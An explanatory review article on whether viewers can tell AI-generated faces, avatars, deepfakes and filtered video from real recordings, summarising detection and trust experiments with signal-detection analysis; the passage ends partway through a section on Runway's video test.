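# AI-generated faces and video filters online: do they mislead viewers about whether a real person is there?

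## What viewers can be wrong about, and how it is measured

Synthetic media means pictures, sound and video that software has generated or heavily altered. Much of it shows people who do not exist, digital copies of real people made with or without their agreement, or real people filmed through an app that changed their faces. These videos appear in the same feeds as ordinary recordings, and in advertisements, lessons and news clips. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have tested whether viewers notice that a video is synthetic, and whether noticing changes what they believe, share or like.

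A viewer might watch a video of a woman explaining how to descale a kettle. If he accepts it at face value, he believes that she exists, that she looks like this, that she said these words, and that a camera filmed her saying them. Together, these four beliefs make up a belief in human presence, the belief that a real person, looking roughly as shown, was in front of a camera and said or did what the viewer sees. Software can make some of the four false and leave the others true.

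If the woman is a synthetic person, an AI-generated figure that depicts nobody real, all four are false. She might instead be an avatar, an AI-animated presenter that is either invented or copied from a real person. YouTube lets adult channel owners create an avatar of themselves. The creator records their face and voice once in a "live selfie", then types a prompt for a video. YouTube's example shows the creator flying above the clouds. YouTube may also check the recordings to confirm that a real person has given permission. A deepfake uses similar techniques to show a real person saying or doing something they did not, though legal definitions vary.

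A beauty filter changes the face of a real person who spoke the words, usually to make it more attractive. Automatic retouching also changes a real recording, but a platform or device does it without the creator choosing it. In 2025 creators noticed that some of their YouTube Shorts looked odd. YouTube's creator liaison, quoted by PPC Land, described an experiment that used machine learning to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025), which draws on BBC reporting, describes skin that came out smoother or more textured and ears that sometimes warped.

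| What is on the screen | She exists | She looks like this | She said these words | A camera filmed her saying them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented presenter | False | False | False | False |
| Consenting creator's avatar | True | Roughly true | False, though she may have written them | False |
| Deepfake of a real person | True | Roughly true | False | False |
| Beauty filter | True | False, by a little or a lot | True | True |
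| Automatic retouching | True | Slightly false | True | True |

Viewers can be wrong about the same things with the avatar as with the deepfake. The two differ in consent, which isn't visible in the picture, so a viewer who correctly spots AI animation still cannot tell which of the two it is. A filter and automatic retouching can also look alike, but the creator chose the filter and may not know about the retouching. *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) points out that in the YouTube case, neither creators nor viewers knew about the retouching. There is also no agreed point at which a filtered face stops being "roughly as shown". A touch of digital lipstick leaves human presence intact, but a filter that makes a face look thirty years younger arguably does not.

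### How software makes or alters a person

A portrait generator is a neural network trained on a very large number of photographs. In the older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces faces while another tries to tell them from photographs, and training continues until the second network does badly. Each point in the generator's "latent space", a compressed numerical map, corresponds to a face, and a point picked at random usually gives a face that belongs to no real person. Many newer generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written description or a picture. For *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 70 real photographs and had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each make a counterpart of every one, so that the real and generated sets showed matched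 people.

Video generators work from a written prompt (text-to-video) or from a picture that serves as the opening frame (image-to-video). The method affects which of a viewer's beliefs are false. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 271 real clips of people speaking in public. An AI model described each clip from four of its frames. Given only that description, a text-to-video generator produced a speaker with similar hair, clothes and lighting who usually didn't match any particular real person. An image-to-video generator started from the first frame of the real clip, so it kept a real person's face and generated the movements that followed. The same program can therefore produce a synthetic person or a deepfake, depending on the picture it is given. A five-second clip took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate on a single data-centre processor, depending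 on the model.

Presenters who talk at length usually come from a "talking head" system. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (2025) gives the usual ingredients as a speech recording and one reference picture. Early programs such as Wav2Lip could match the lips in an existing video to new speech but could not make larger changes such as moving the head; more recent ones, according to the short history in *EditYourself* (2026), generate the talking head from a single image or video. The avatar company HeyGen sets out a current commercial version in *Avatar V* (2026):

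1. The customer supplies a video of the person, anything from a few seconds to several minutes long.
2. A voice model copies the voice from as little as ten seconds of sound and reads out a typed script.
3. An image model combines several frames of the video into a still of the person in a new setting.
4. A video model generates lips, face and gestures to fit the speech, drawing on the original video for the person's habits of expression and rhythm of talking.
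5. A last model sharpens the result to high definition.

At no point does the person have to say any of the words.

Some deepfakes start from a real performance. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, filmed an actor giving a short lecture, used software to transfer the actor's facial movements onto a still portrait, and pasted the moving portrait back over the actor's head. A second program, trained on about 14 minutes of recorded sentences, converted the narration into another voice. None of the five rows quite covers this case, in which a real person spoke the words on camera but the video has a different face and voice.

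Filters alter a real face, often while the camera is running. Older filters find landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, fit a three-dimensional mesh to them and lay graphics on top. Google Research's *Real-Time AR Self-Expression with Machine Learning* describes virtual glasses and lipstick that work this way. These filters may glitch when a hand passes in front of the face. TikTok's Bold Glamour covers the face more seamlessly because, according to a filter consultant quoted in Gizmodo, it processes the camera image itself.

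Vakunov and Svystun (2025), in *From massive models to mobile magic*, explain how YouTube's effects redraw a face on a phone. The software locates the face with a mesh, crops and straightens it, redraws it with a small neural network, and warps the new face back onto the frame. To run at 30 frames a second, it must finish all of this within 33 milliseconds. The small network learned its one effect from thousands of before-and-after pairs that a larger, slower generator produced.

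Traditional beauty filters change particular features according to fixed rules. Nguyen and Htin (2025), in *Regression Guided Strategy to Automated Facial Beauty Optimization through Image Synthesis*, instead turn a photograph into a point in a GAN's latent space and move the point towards faces that another network, trained to rate beauty, scores higher. The whole face can change at once, so there is no single altered feature for a viewer to notice. Some effects, such as YouTube's "Always smile" and "Never blink", also change what the face does, so the viewer sees an expression that the person never made.

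### Labels and hidden marks

AI involvement can be recorded in a disclosure label, which is visible to viewers, or in a machine-readable mark, which only software can read. The mark can be a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, or metadata about the file's origin, as in the industry standard C2PA. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade, traces four steps from mark to label: the generator embeds a mark, the publisher declares the AI content, the platform reads the mark or runs its own detector, and the platform displays a label. The mark can be stripped out along the way, and viewers see no notice until the last step.

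Videos made with YouTube's avatar tool carry both. YouTube puts its label for realistic AI content directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. Even a prominent label would not tell viewers which of the four beliefs to give up if it said only that a video is "altered or synthetic", the wording of YouTube's question to creators. That description fits both an invented presenter and a real one with a changed face.

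### Counting mistakes

Most detection experiments use a forced choice, in which participants see one item at a time and must call it real or fake. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, nine AI-generated and nine human-made. The simplest score is overall accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) scored 3,132 answers this way, from 87 participants who each judged 36 clips, half of them real.

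Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes people make, so researchers also report two other numbers. The hit rate is the share of fake items that people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that people call fake. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because people who call some real videos fake will also call some fakes fake, even when nothing in the fakes gives them away. Shykula and colleagues make this point about one image-to-video generator. Viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so the hit rate is little evidence that they could spot the generated ones.

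Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, turns the two rates into one measure of ability. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains it, each item gives the observer a noisy amount of evidence, and the observer answers "yes" (here, "fake") whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Real and fake items each produce a bell curve of evidence. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d-prime:

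d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If people call the same share of fakes and real items fake, d-prime is zero. The threshold, or criterion, separately measures a general leaning towards one answer.

An invented example shows why the separation is useful. Two groups each judge 100 real and 100 fake videos. The suspicious group calls 80 of the fakes fake, and also 40 of the real videos. The trusting group calls 60 of the fakes fake and 20 of the real videos. Both groups give 140 right answers out of 200, an accuracy of 70%. Their d-prime is also the same:

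- suspicious group: z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09
- trusting group: z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09

The two groups tell real from fake equally well, but the suspicious group tends to answer "fake" and the trusting group tends to answer "real". They get the same accuracy score on a test where half the items are fake, but their scores would differ in a feed where 5 videos in 100 are fake. The suspicious group would catch 4 of the 5 fakes and wrongly call 38 of the 95 real videos fake, for an accuracy of 61%. The trusting group would catch 3 fakes and wrongly call 19 real videos fake, for an accuracy of 79%.

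Viewers with the same accuracy can also differ in how well they distinguish AI portraits from real ones. When Kim and colleagues gave their portrait test to AI models, Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% scored by adults in their twenties. Its d-prime was 3.41, against about 2.4 for the young adults, which means it separated the two kinds of picture much better. This advantage didn't show in its accuracy because it was so biased towards answering "AI".

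A participant who catches all nine fakes has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Xue and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction that adds half an answer to each count and one to each total, so nine out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10. This makes individual d-prime scores from short tests rough, and averages over many participants are more reliable.

None of these scores suits a filtered face very well. The woman with the kettle is real and so is her speech, but "real or fake?" has no clear right answer if software has narrowed her nose. Researchers studying filters have to ask viewers about something else, such as how old or attractive she looks with and without the filter.

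### Detection, harm, persuasion and dislike

A viewer who takes a synthetic presenter in a kettle advertisement for a real woman has failed to detect that she is synthetic. If the presenter's advice is sound, the mistake may do the viewer no harm. Harmful deception requires a loss that follows from the false belief, as when someone buys a cream because of skin that a filter produced, or sends money to a deepfaked relative. Persuasion does not require a false belief about the presenter, since a viewer can know that an avatar is reading the advertisement and still buy the kettle. Dislike depends as much on what viewers suspect as on what is true, so they can also dislike a real presenter whose face is unusually smooth.

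Wegmann and colleagues measured several of these outcomes in one experiment and found that only some of them changed. They showed 365 American adults one of four versions of a seven-minute lesson about viruses: the original recording, or the same lesson with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. Of those who saw the version with both, 54% said that someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original. Ratings of the message's credibility fell from 6.18 to 5.64 on a seven-point scale. Neither how much people learned nor how much they liked the video differed significantly between versions. Whether the synthetic presenter appears harmful therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The materials date from 2023 and each version was a single video, so the size of the fall in credibility is weak evidence about current avatars.

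Participants who thought the video was altered also tended to find it less credible, with a correlation of −0.40. Suspicion may have lowered their trust, or people who already found the lesson unconvincing may have been quicker to suspect the video. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling only one group that the presenter is AI-generated, since the video stays the same and only the belief changes. This kind of experiment cannot show how many viewers would have noticed without being told.

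Detection tests may overstate what viewers notice in ordinary life, because asking "real or fake?" makes people look for fakes, and someone scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt. Tests can also understate it. Shykula and colleagues cut their clips to five seconds and muted them, which removed the voice and any mismatch between sound and lips. A detection score also doesn't predict what viewers do next. A viewer may share a clip knowing that it is AI-made because it is funny, so Xue and colleagues asked separately how likely people were to share each video with family or friends. A researcher studying whether a synthetic presenter persuades viewers needs a comparison group that hears the same words from a filmed person, and another group that knows the presenter is synthetic, to tell whether the deception caused the persuasion.

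## Experiments with still portraits

Still portraits are the simplest synthetic people to test. They are quick to generate, they need no speech or movement, and one participant can judge a hundred in a sitting. The best-known experiments used images from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network from 2020, so their results are about an older generation of pictures.

Much of the later work builds on *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) and a companion paper from the same year. Nightingale and Farid used StyleGAN2 to make 400 faces of varied age, race and gender, and compared them with real photographs. Scientific American reported that 315 people asked to tell the two apart were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who had some training first, reached about 59%. A further 223 people rated how trustworthy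 the faces looked on a seven-point scale, giving the synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48.

### AI hyperrealism

The overall score of 48.2%, which is close to chance, combines different results for White faces and other faces. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same 315 people's answers by the race of the face. Participants had called White AI faces human 69.5% of the time, but had called photographs of White people human only 52.2% of the time. For all other faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, so people were guessing. Miller and colleagues called the pattern for White faces AI hyperrealism, meaning that people judge some AI faces to be human more often than they judge real faces to be human.

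They then repeated the test on 124 White American adults, each of whom judged 50 AI and 50 real White faces of one sex. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. They therefore correctly identified about 34% of the AI faces (the hit rate) and mistook about 49% of the real faces for AI (the false-alarm rate). The average d-prime, a measure of how well people distinguish the two, was −0.49. A negative d-prime means that people responded to a real difference between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted which kind it indicated. The three faces most often judged human were all AI-generated.

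Miller and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the difference between races. About 69% of the faces StyleGAN2 was trained on were White. A generator tends towards whatever is most common in its training pictures, so its White faces may look especially typical, and typical faces look convincing. This explanation fits the results, but it is still an inference. A direct test would compare generators trained on different mixtures of faces, which they leave to future research.

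The researchers also identified which features misled people. A separate group of 610 participants, who didn't know that any of the faces were artificial, each rated them on one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry, familiarity or how alive the eyes looked. People in the detection test had tended to call a face human if it was well proportioned, familiar and hard to remember, but StyleGAN2's faces were better proportioned, more familiar and harder to remember than the real ones. People used some cues correctly, such as treating very attractive or symmetrical faces as suspect, but the misleading cues outweighed these. A simple machine-learning model using only the 14 ratings sorted AI from human faces with 94% accuracy, so the qualities people perceived contained enough information to tell the faces apart, but people misinterpreted them.

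### Why an average face looks both familiar and artificial

Psychologists often picture faces as points in a "face-space", where each dimension is a way faces differ and the average face is at the centre. Most people are close to average on each dimension, so faces near the centre have many near neighbours. These faces look familiar and are easy to forget because they resemble many faces the viewer has already seen.

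Far fewer people are close to average in every respect than in any single one. Suppose faces vary on ten independent dimensions and 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average on each. Only about 2% of people (0.68 multiplied by itself ten times) would be that close to average on all ten. A generator that favours the middle of the range produces such faces far more often than they appear in photographs. So although a very average face looks normal, it is more likely to be artificial in a mixed set of pictures.

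*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) describes a reason why GANs in particular tend to produce average-looking faces. A setting called the "truncation trick" makes the generator avoid unusual combinations of features, which reduces both the flaws and the variety in the pictures.

Some people seem able to use this cue. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026), a study from UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University, compared 36 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, with 89 motivated controls. The researchers removed pictures with obvious flaws, then had each participant judge 200 White faces, half of them AI-generated. The controls were right 50.7% of the time and the super-recognisers 57.3% (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*).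 Neural networks built to recognise identities placed the AI faces nearer the centre of face-space than the real ones. The nearer a face was to the centre, the more likely super-recognisers were to call it AI. The controls showed no such pattern. They relied more on age, and often assumed that an older-looking face was real.

Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy further, but combining those of controls did not. Pooling cancels out individual errors, but not errors that everyone makes because they miss the same cue. Even so, 57.3% is a poor score for the best face-recognisers available, and Dunn told Dolan that some of the best individual performers were not super-recognisers.

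Ivory and Nightingale give a reason for caution about the averageness account. They located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face lay from the average real face of the same race and gender. The AI faces were more average overall, but when the faces were divided into 24 groups by source, race and gender, more average faces were no harder or easier to classify in any group. This is compatible with Dunn and colleagues' result if ordinary viewers, like the controls in that study, don't use averageness as a cue. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that averageness makes AI faces convincing to those viewers. However, the landmarks record only the geometry of a face, not its skin or hair. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) also found, in a memory experiment, that people later recognised AI faces better than human ones, which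 is odd if AI faces are average and forgettable.

### Newer generators

UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) quotes Dunn's warning about faces from "the most advanced face-generation systems", but according to the security company Bitdefender, the faces in that experiment came from StyleGAN2. Experiments with newer generators have given rather different results.

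McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, compared real photographs, StyleGAN2 faces and faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which generates images starting from noise. The 169 participants classified faces correctly 58.4% of the time and found the Firefly faces less realistic than the older StyleGAN2 faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

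Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, generated all their synthetic faces with Firefly. In their experiment, 172 people aged 18 to 30 viewed 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants judged about 57% of the synthetic faces and about 26% of the real ones to be synthetic, a d-prime of 0.85, so the hyperrealism reported earlier was absent. They also rated the synthetic faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues found with StyleGAN2.

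The highest scores come from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The AI portraits were again counterparts of real photographs, made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 from prompts that each generator produced itself. In an online test from August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits and were right 85.2% of the time.

| Experiment | AI faces made with | People tested | Right answers |
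|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | 315 | 48.2% |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, White faces only | 124 | about 43% |
| Dunn and colleagues, controls | StyleGAN2, White faces only | 89 | 50.7% |
| Dunn and colleagues, super-recognisers | StyleGAN2, White faces only | 36 | 57.3% |
| McGuire and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and Adobe Firefly | 169 | 58.4% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65.5% |
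| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 1,664 | 85.2% |

People did better against the newer generators, perhaps because the pictures differed in photographic style rather than because AI portraits are getting worse. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of photographs from Flickr, and most of these experiments drew their real faces from the same collection. StyleGAN2's faces may therefore share the framing, lighting and camera quality of the real pictures. Firefly, ChatGPT and Imagen were trained on other material, so the style of their portraits could reveal that they were AI-generated even if the face itself were perfect. The cues people reported fit this idea. Kim and Kim's phone users scored about four percentage points higher if they said they had looked at texture, and about two points higher if they had looked for a painting-like appearance. In the experiment by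 Ivory and colleagues, skin smoothness was the only reported cue associated with better accuracy.

Participants may also have learned from seeing more AI pictures, although Kim and Kim warn that a single experiment can't show that people have improved. The result for ChatGPT isn't settled either. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) also used ChatGPT, making faces of celebrities and of people who don't exist, but reached the opposite conclusion in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. The result may depend on how researchers prompt ChatGPT and which pictures they choose.

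### Age, device and confidence

Accuracy averaged 85.2% but varied widely between people. Among the 1,330 people who took Kim and Kim's test on a phone, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or roughly 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among the 334 who used a computer, it fell by about 0.23 points a year, or 9 points over the same span. Women in their sixties scored 16 points below men of that age on phones, but this gap did not appear on computers. Phone users identified fewer of ChatGPT's portraits (79.9%) than of Imagen's (88.3%).

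A small screen may make the task harder for older people, but participants chose their own device, and 65-year-olds who take an online quiz on a computer may differ in other ways from those who use a smaller screen. Few older people took the test on a computer, so the comparison is least reliable for them. Participants also came through social media and online communities to a game-like test that gave them a score and a title at the end. People who enjoy spotting AI pictures were probably more likely to take part and to share the link, which would raise the average score.

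Findings on confidence also vary with the generator. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, people who mistook more AI faces for human were more confident (a correlation of 0.39). About half of the participants did worse than chance and tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Dunn and colleagues found that confidence rose with accuracy among super-recognisers but was unrelated to it among controls. With Firefly faces, Ivory and colleagues' participants were somewhat more confident when they were right, averaging 3.83 on a five-point scale, than when they were wrong, averaging 3.51. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, those who felt more confident about detecting AI did better (a correlation of 0.41).

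These results fit together if confidence depends on how strongly a face displays the cues that the viewer uses. People misinterpreted the cues in StyleGAN2's White faces, so the same features made them both confident and wrong. Strong cues make viewers confident and correct when they interpret them correctly, as they seem to do with smooth skin in newer pictures. On this reading, overconfidence is most likely when a generator improves on the flaws that people have learned to look for, and isn't a fixed trait of viewers. Kim and Kim's correlation deserves less weight than the others because they asked for one general rating after the test, when participants already had a sense of how easy it had been.

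*Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that used only photographs of real people. Most participants confidently called many of them fake, and their impressions of the faces, including how attractive they found them, strongly influenced their answers. Viewers can therefore mistake a real person's profile picture for a fake because of how that person looks.

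### Training people to spot AI faces

Training can teach people to look for errors in a picture or to change how they read the whole face. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested the first approach with 283 super-recognisers and 381 people of typical ability, using faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. About five minutes of training on common rendering errors improved accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. Super-recognisers were better before training and gained just as much from it, so they were probably already using cues other than rendering errors.

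Error-spotting is a weak defence because a fraudster can discard pictures with visible errors, such as odd ears. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, therefore taught people to attend to the impressions that Miller and colleagues had measured: how distinctive, memorable, well proportioned, symmetrical, attractive and expressive a face looks. Untrained viewers take good proportions as a sign of a real person, so part of the training is to teach them that good proportions suggest an AI-generated face.

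In results published in June 2026, accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" after less than an hour of training, and people also answered faster, according to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, from the University of Victoria in Canada. For someone who starts at 50%, that could mean a rise to about 65% if the figure is relative, or to about 80% if it is in percentage points. The Canadian team repeated the training with new participants and saw a similar gain. The best performers came close to a perfect score, but they were judging StyleGAN faces. According to Dawel in ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the next step is to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

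The benefit of training may not carry over fully to other generators, because training teaches people whether each cue suggests a real or an AI-generated face, and that can change. Someone who has learned that AI faces are undistinctive would do worse than before on Ivory and colleagues' Firefly faces, which people found more distinctive than the real ones. Ivory and Nightingale say that diffusion models don't use the truncation trick, which pushes GAN faces towards the average. But their landmark measurements put Firefly's faces almost as close to the average as StyleGAN2's, so a viewer who could learn to judge geometry alone might keep some of the benefit. Lessons about proportion and symmetry seem more likely to carry over than lessons about distinctiveness, but nobody has yet shown that any of them do.

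A test of this would need to report false alarms as well as hits, because training may only make people more suspicious. According to Ivory and colleagues, training in the experiment by McGuire and colleagues made people more sceptical but not more accurate.

### Do people trust AI faces more?

In July 2026 Lancaster University announced that people still rate AI faces as more trustworthy than real ones. The finding comes from McGuire and colleagues' second experiment, in which new participants rated 96 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Real faces averaged 4.03, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and Firefly faces 4.70.

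Participants rated the Firefly faces 0.67 of a point more trustworthy than real ones, about a ninth of the scale's range. All three averages were close to the midpoint, so people found the typical Firefly face slightly trustworthy and the typical real face neutral. The gap between StyleGAN2 and real faces was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 that Nightingale and Farid found in 2022 with faces from the same collection. The claim that AI faces are becoming more trustworthy therefore depends on the results for one newer product, Firefly.

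Happy faces look more trustworthy, but smiling is probably not the cause for StyleGAN, whose faces tend to look less emotional than real ones, according to the University of Aberdeen's announcement of the training research. Smiling could still be the cause for Firefly. Ivory and Nightingale, who reanalysed the ratings, did not include happiness in their model and name it as one possible reason for the differences they could not explain.

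Averageness explains only part of why people trusted the AI-generated faces more than real ones. More average faces earned more trust in five of the eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, three of the eight groups of Firefly faces and two of the eight groups of real faces. StyleGAN2 faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real faces, and across the eight groups each standard deviation of averageness was associated with about 0.29 points more trust. A rough estimate from the study's figures is therefore that averageness accounts for 0.15 points, a little under half of StyleGAN2's advantage over real faces. The same calculation for Firefly gives less than 0.1 of its 0.67-point advantage. Firefly's faces were no more average than StyleGAN2's, so averageness can't be why people trusted Firefly's faces more than StyleGAN2's.

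The choice of images may also have affected the ratings. The researchers removed synthetic pictures with visible flaws, which probably raised the ratings of the rest. The real faces came from photographs that people had put on Flickr, while Adobe trained Firefly partly on its stock photographs, which tend to show pleasant, well-lit people. Participants may therefore have been comparing stock photography with snapshots. Ivory and Nightingale found that brightness and head angle added nothing useful to their model, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but they did not measure clothes, hair or background. Comparing Firefly's faces with real stock photographs would largely settle whether the difference in photographic style affected the ratings.

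People rated the Firefly faces as the most trustworthy, although they found them less realistic than StyleGAN2's, so a face can apparently look trustworthy without looking especially real. None of these experiments measured whether people who trusted a stranger's face would send that stranger money.

### From portraits to presenters

Portrait experiments most resemble ordinary life when viewers see only a still picture, such as a dating profile photo or a video thumbnail. Even then, the background can help viewers tell whether a face is AI-generated. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people could no longer tell AI faces from human ones once the researchers removed the background.

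A single portrait also can't show whether a face stays the same when it turns, whether the lips fit the words, or whether the words suit the person and the place. Skill at judging portraits may not help much with these other cues. When Ivory and colleagues had the same 172 people judge real and cloned voices, the participants were right only 54% of the time. Their performance with faces explained about 2% of the variation in their performance with voices. Ivory and colleagues also note that the link between recognising faces and detecting fakes, which gave super-recognisers their small advantage, does not consistently extend to video.

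## Experiments with video of people

Video generators get some movements wrong, and viewers sometimes notice. How often they notice depends on which program made the clip, whether it has sound, and whether anyone has asked them to look for fakes.

### Five seconds of a stranger speaking

For DF26, Shykula and colleagues chose scenes that a disinformation campaign might imitate: people talking to a webcam, officials at a podium and guests in a studio. DF26 contains 271 real clips and 2,420 made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Every clip shows one person, lasts five seconds and has no sound or on-screen text.

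The researchers then mixed DF26 with two collections of older kinds of fake, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, in which software swaps a face, animates a portrait or matches the lips to new speech. Each session had 30 clips, five real and five fake from each collection. Viewers could replay a clip up to ten times and did not know how many were fake. The team collected 232 sessions without recording who took part. They estimated from the timing that the sessions came from 118 people, mostly students at technical universities.

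Viewers identified 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections (76.0%, 75.5% and 72.8%, respectively), so the gap comes from the fakes.

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, and their title declares that "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". But 50% is the wrong yardstick for a hit rate. Viewers called only 24.0% of DF26's real clips fake, so they called fakes fake more than twice as often as they did real clips. In terms of d-prime, which measures how well viewers separate the two, the result is:

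z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 + 0.706 = 0.77

A viewer with this d-prime and no bias towards either answer would be right about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives a d-prime of 1.35 for CelebDF++ and 1.13 for DeepSpeak v2. Viewers were clearly worse with the new clips, but they could still tell the difference a little.

The average also hides a wide spread between generators. Three of the seven worked both from a written description and from the first frame of a real clip, so there are ten results:

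| Generator | Starting point | Fakes caught | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real frame | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | Real frame | 33.6% | 0.28 |
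| LTX 2.3 | Real frame | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Each row is based on roughly 100 to 130 answers, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall hit rate calculated from the row counts is 51.1%, slightly below the published 52.6%.

LTX 2.3 working from a real frame was the quickest of the open-source models to run, and viewers could not spot its clips as AI-generated. A real opening frame gives the model a real face, real lighting and the look of a real camera, and a five-second clip leaves little time for the movement to go wrong. With LTX and Wan 2.2, viewers caught about 20 percentage points fewer of the clips that started from a real frame than of those that started from text. HunyuanVideo showed no such gap.

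Viewers spotted Grok Imagine's clips most easily, although it had the highest rating of the seven generators on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks generators by people's preferences between videos. People may prefer a polished, vivid clip even if it doesn't look like a webcam recording. Overall, viewers caught about 65% of the clips from the four commercial generators and 41% of those from the three open-source ones.

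Older fakes also varied in how easy they were to detect. Viewers caught 94% of the CelebDF++ clips made with LivePortrait, which animates a still picture, but only 42% of those made with HifiFace, a face-swapping program. A face swap keeps the body, the background and most of the movement of a real recording, so it is partly based on real footage, as is a clip that starts from a real frame.

### From a test to a feed

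Half of the clips in each DF26 session were fake. If a feed instead contained 50 fake clips in every 1,000, and viewers judged clips as they did in the experiment, they would catch about 26 of the 50 fakes and also call 228 of the 950 real clips fake. Only about one in ten of the 254 clips they called fake would actually be fake.

Catching more of the fakes would not change this result much. If every synthetic clip came from Grok Imagine, viewers would catch 38 of the 50, but only one in seven of the clips they called fake would be synthetic. Reducing false alarms would help more. With DF26's hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, more than a third of the clips called fake would be synthetic. At the false-alarm rate that Shykula and colleagues measured, synthetic clips would have to make up about 31% of the feed before half of the clips that viewers called fake were synthetic.

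*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people shown fewer fakes were more likely to mistake real speeches for fake ones. The 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated, without knowing the proportion. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who saw only 4 fakes called a larger share of both real and fake speeches fake, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. They were 7.2 percentage points worse at recognising real speeches than people who saw 16 fakes, and 5.8 points better at catching fakes. Viewers in the DF26 experiment, who also didn't know the proportion, tended to call about half of the clips real.

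So the rarity of fakes alone doesn't seem to make people less suspicious during a test. Outside a test, they may not be looking for fakes at all. If so, the feed calculation overestimates both the false alarms and the number of fakes people catch.

### Tests that seem to disagree

Runway claims in *The Turing Reel*, a test of its own Gen-4.5 generator from January 2026, that fewer than 10% of people could tell real video from AI. The company had 1,043 people judge 20 five-second clips each, half real and half generated from the first frame of a real clip. It generated each AI clip once and used the result, so it did not pick the most convincing attempts.

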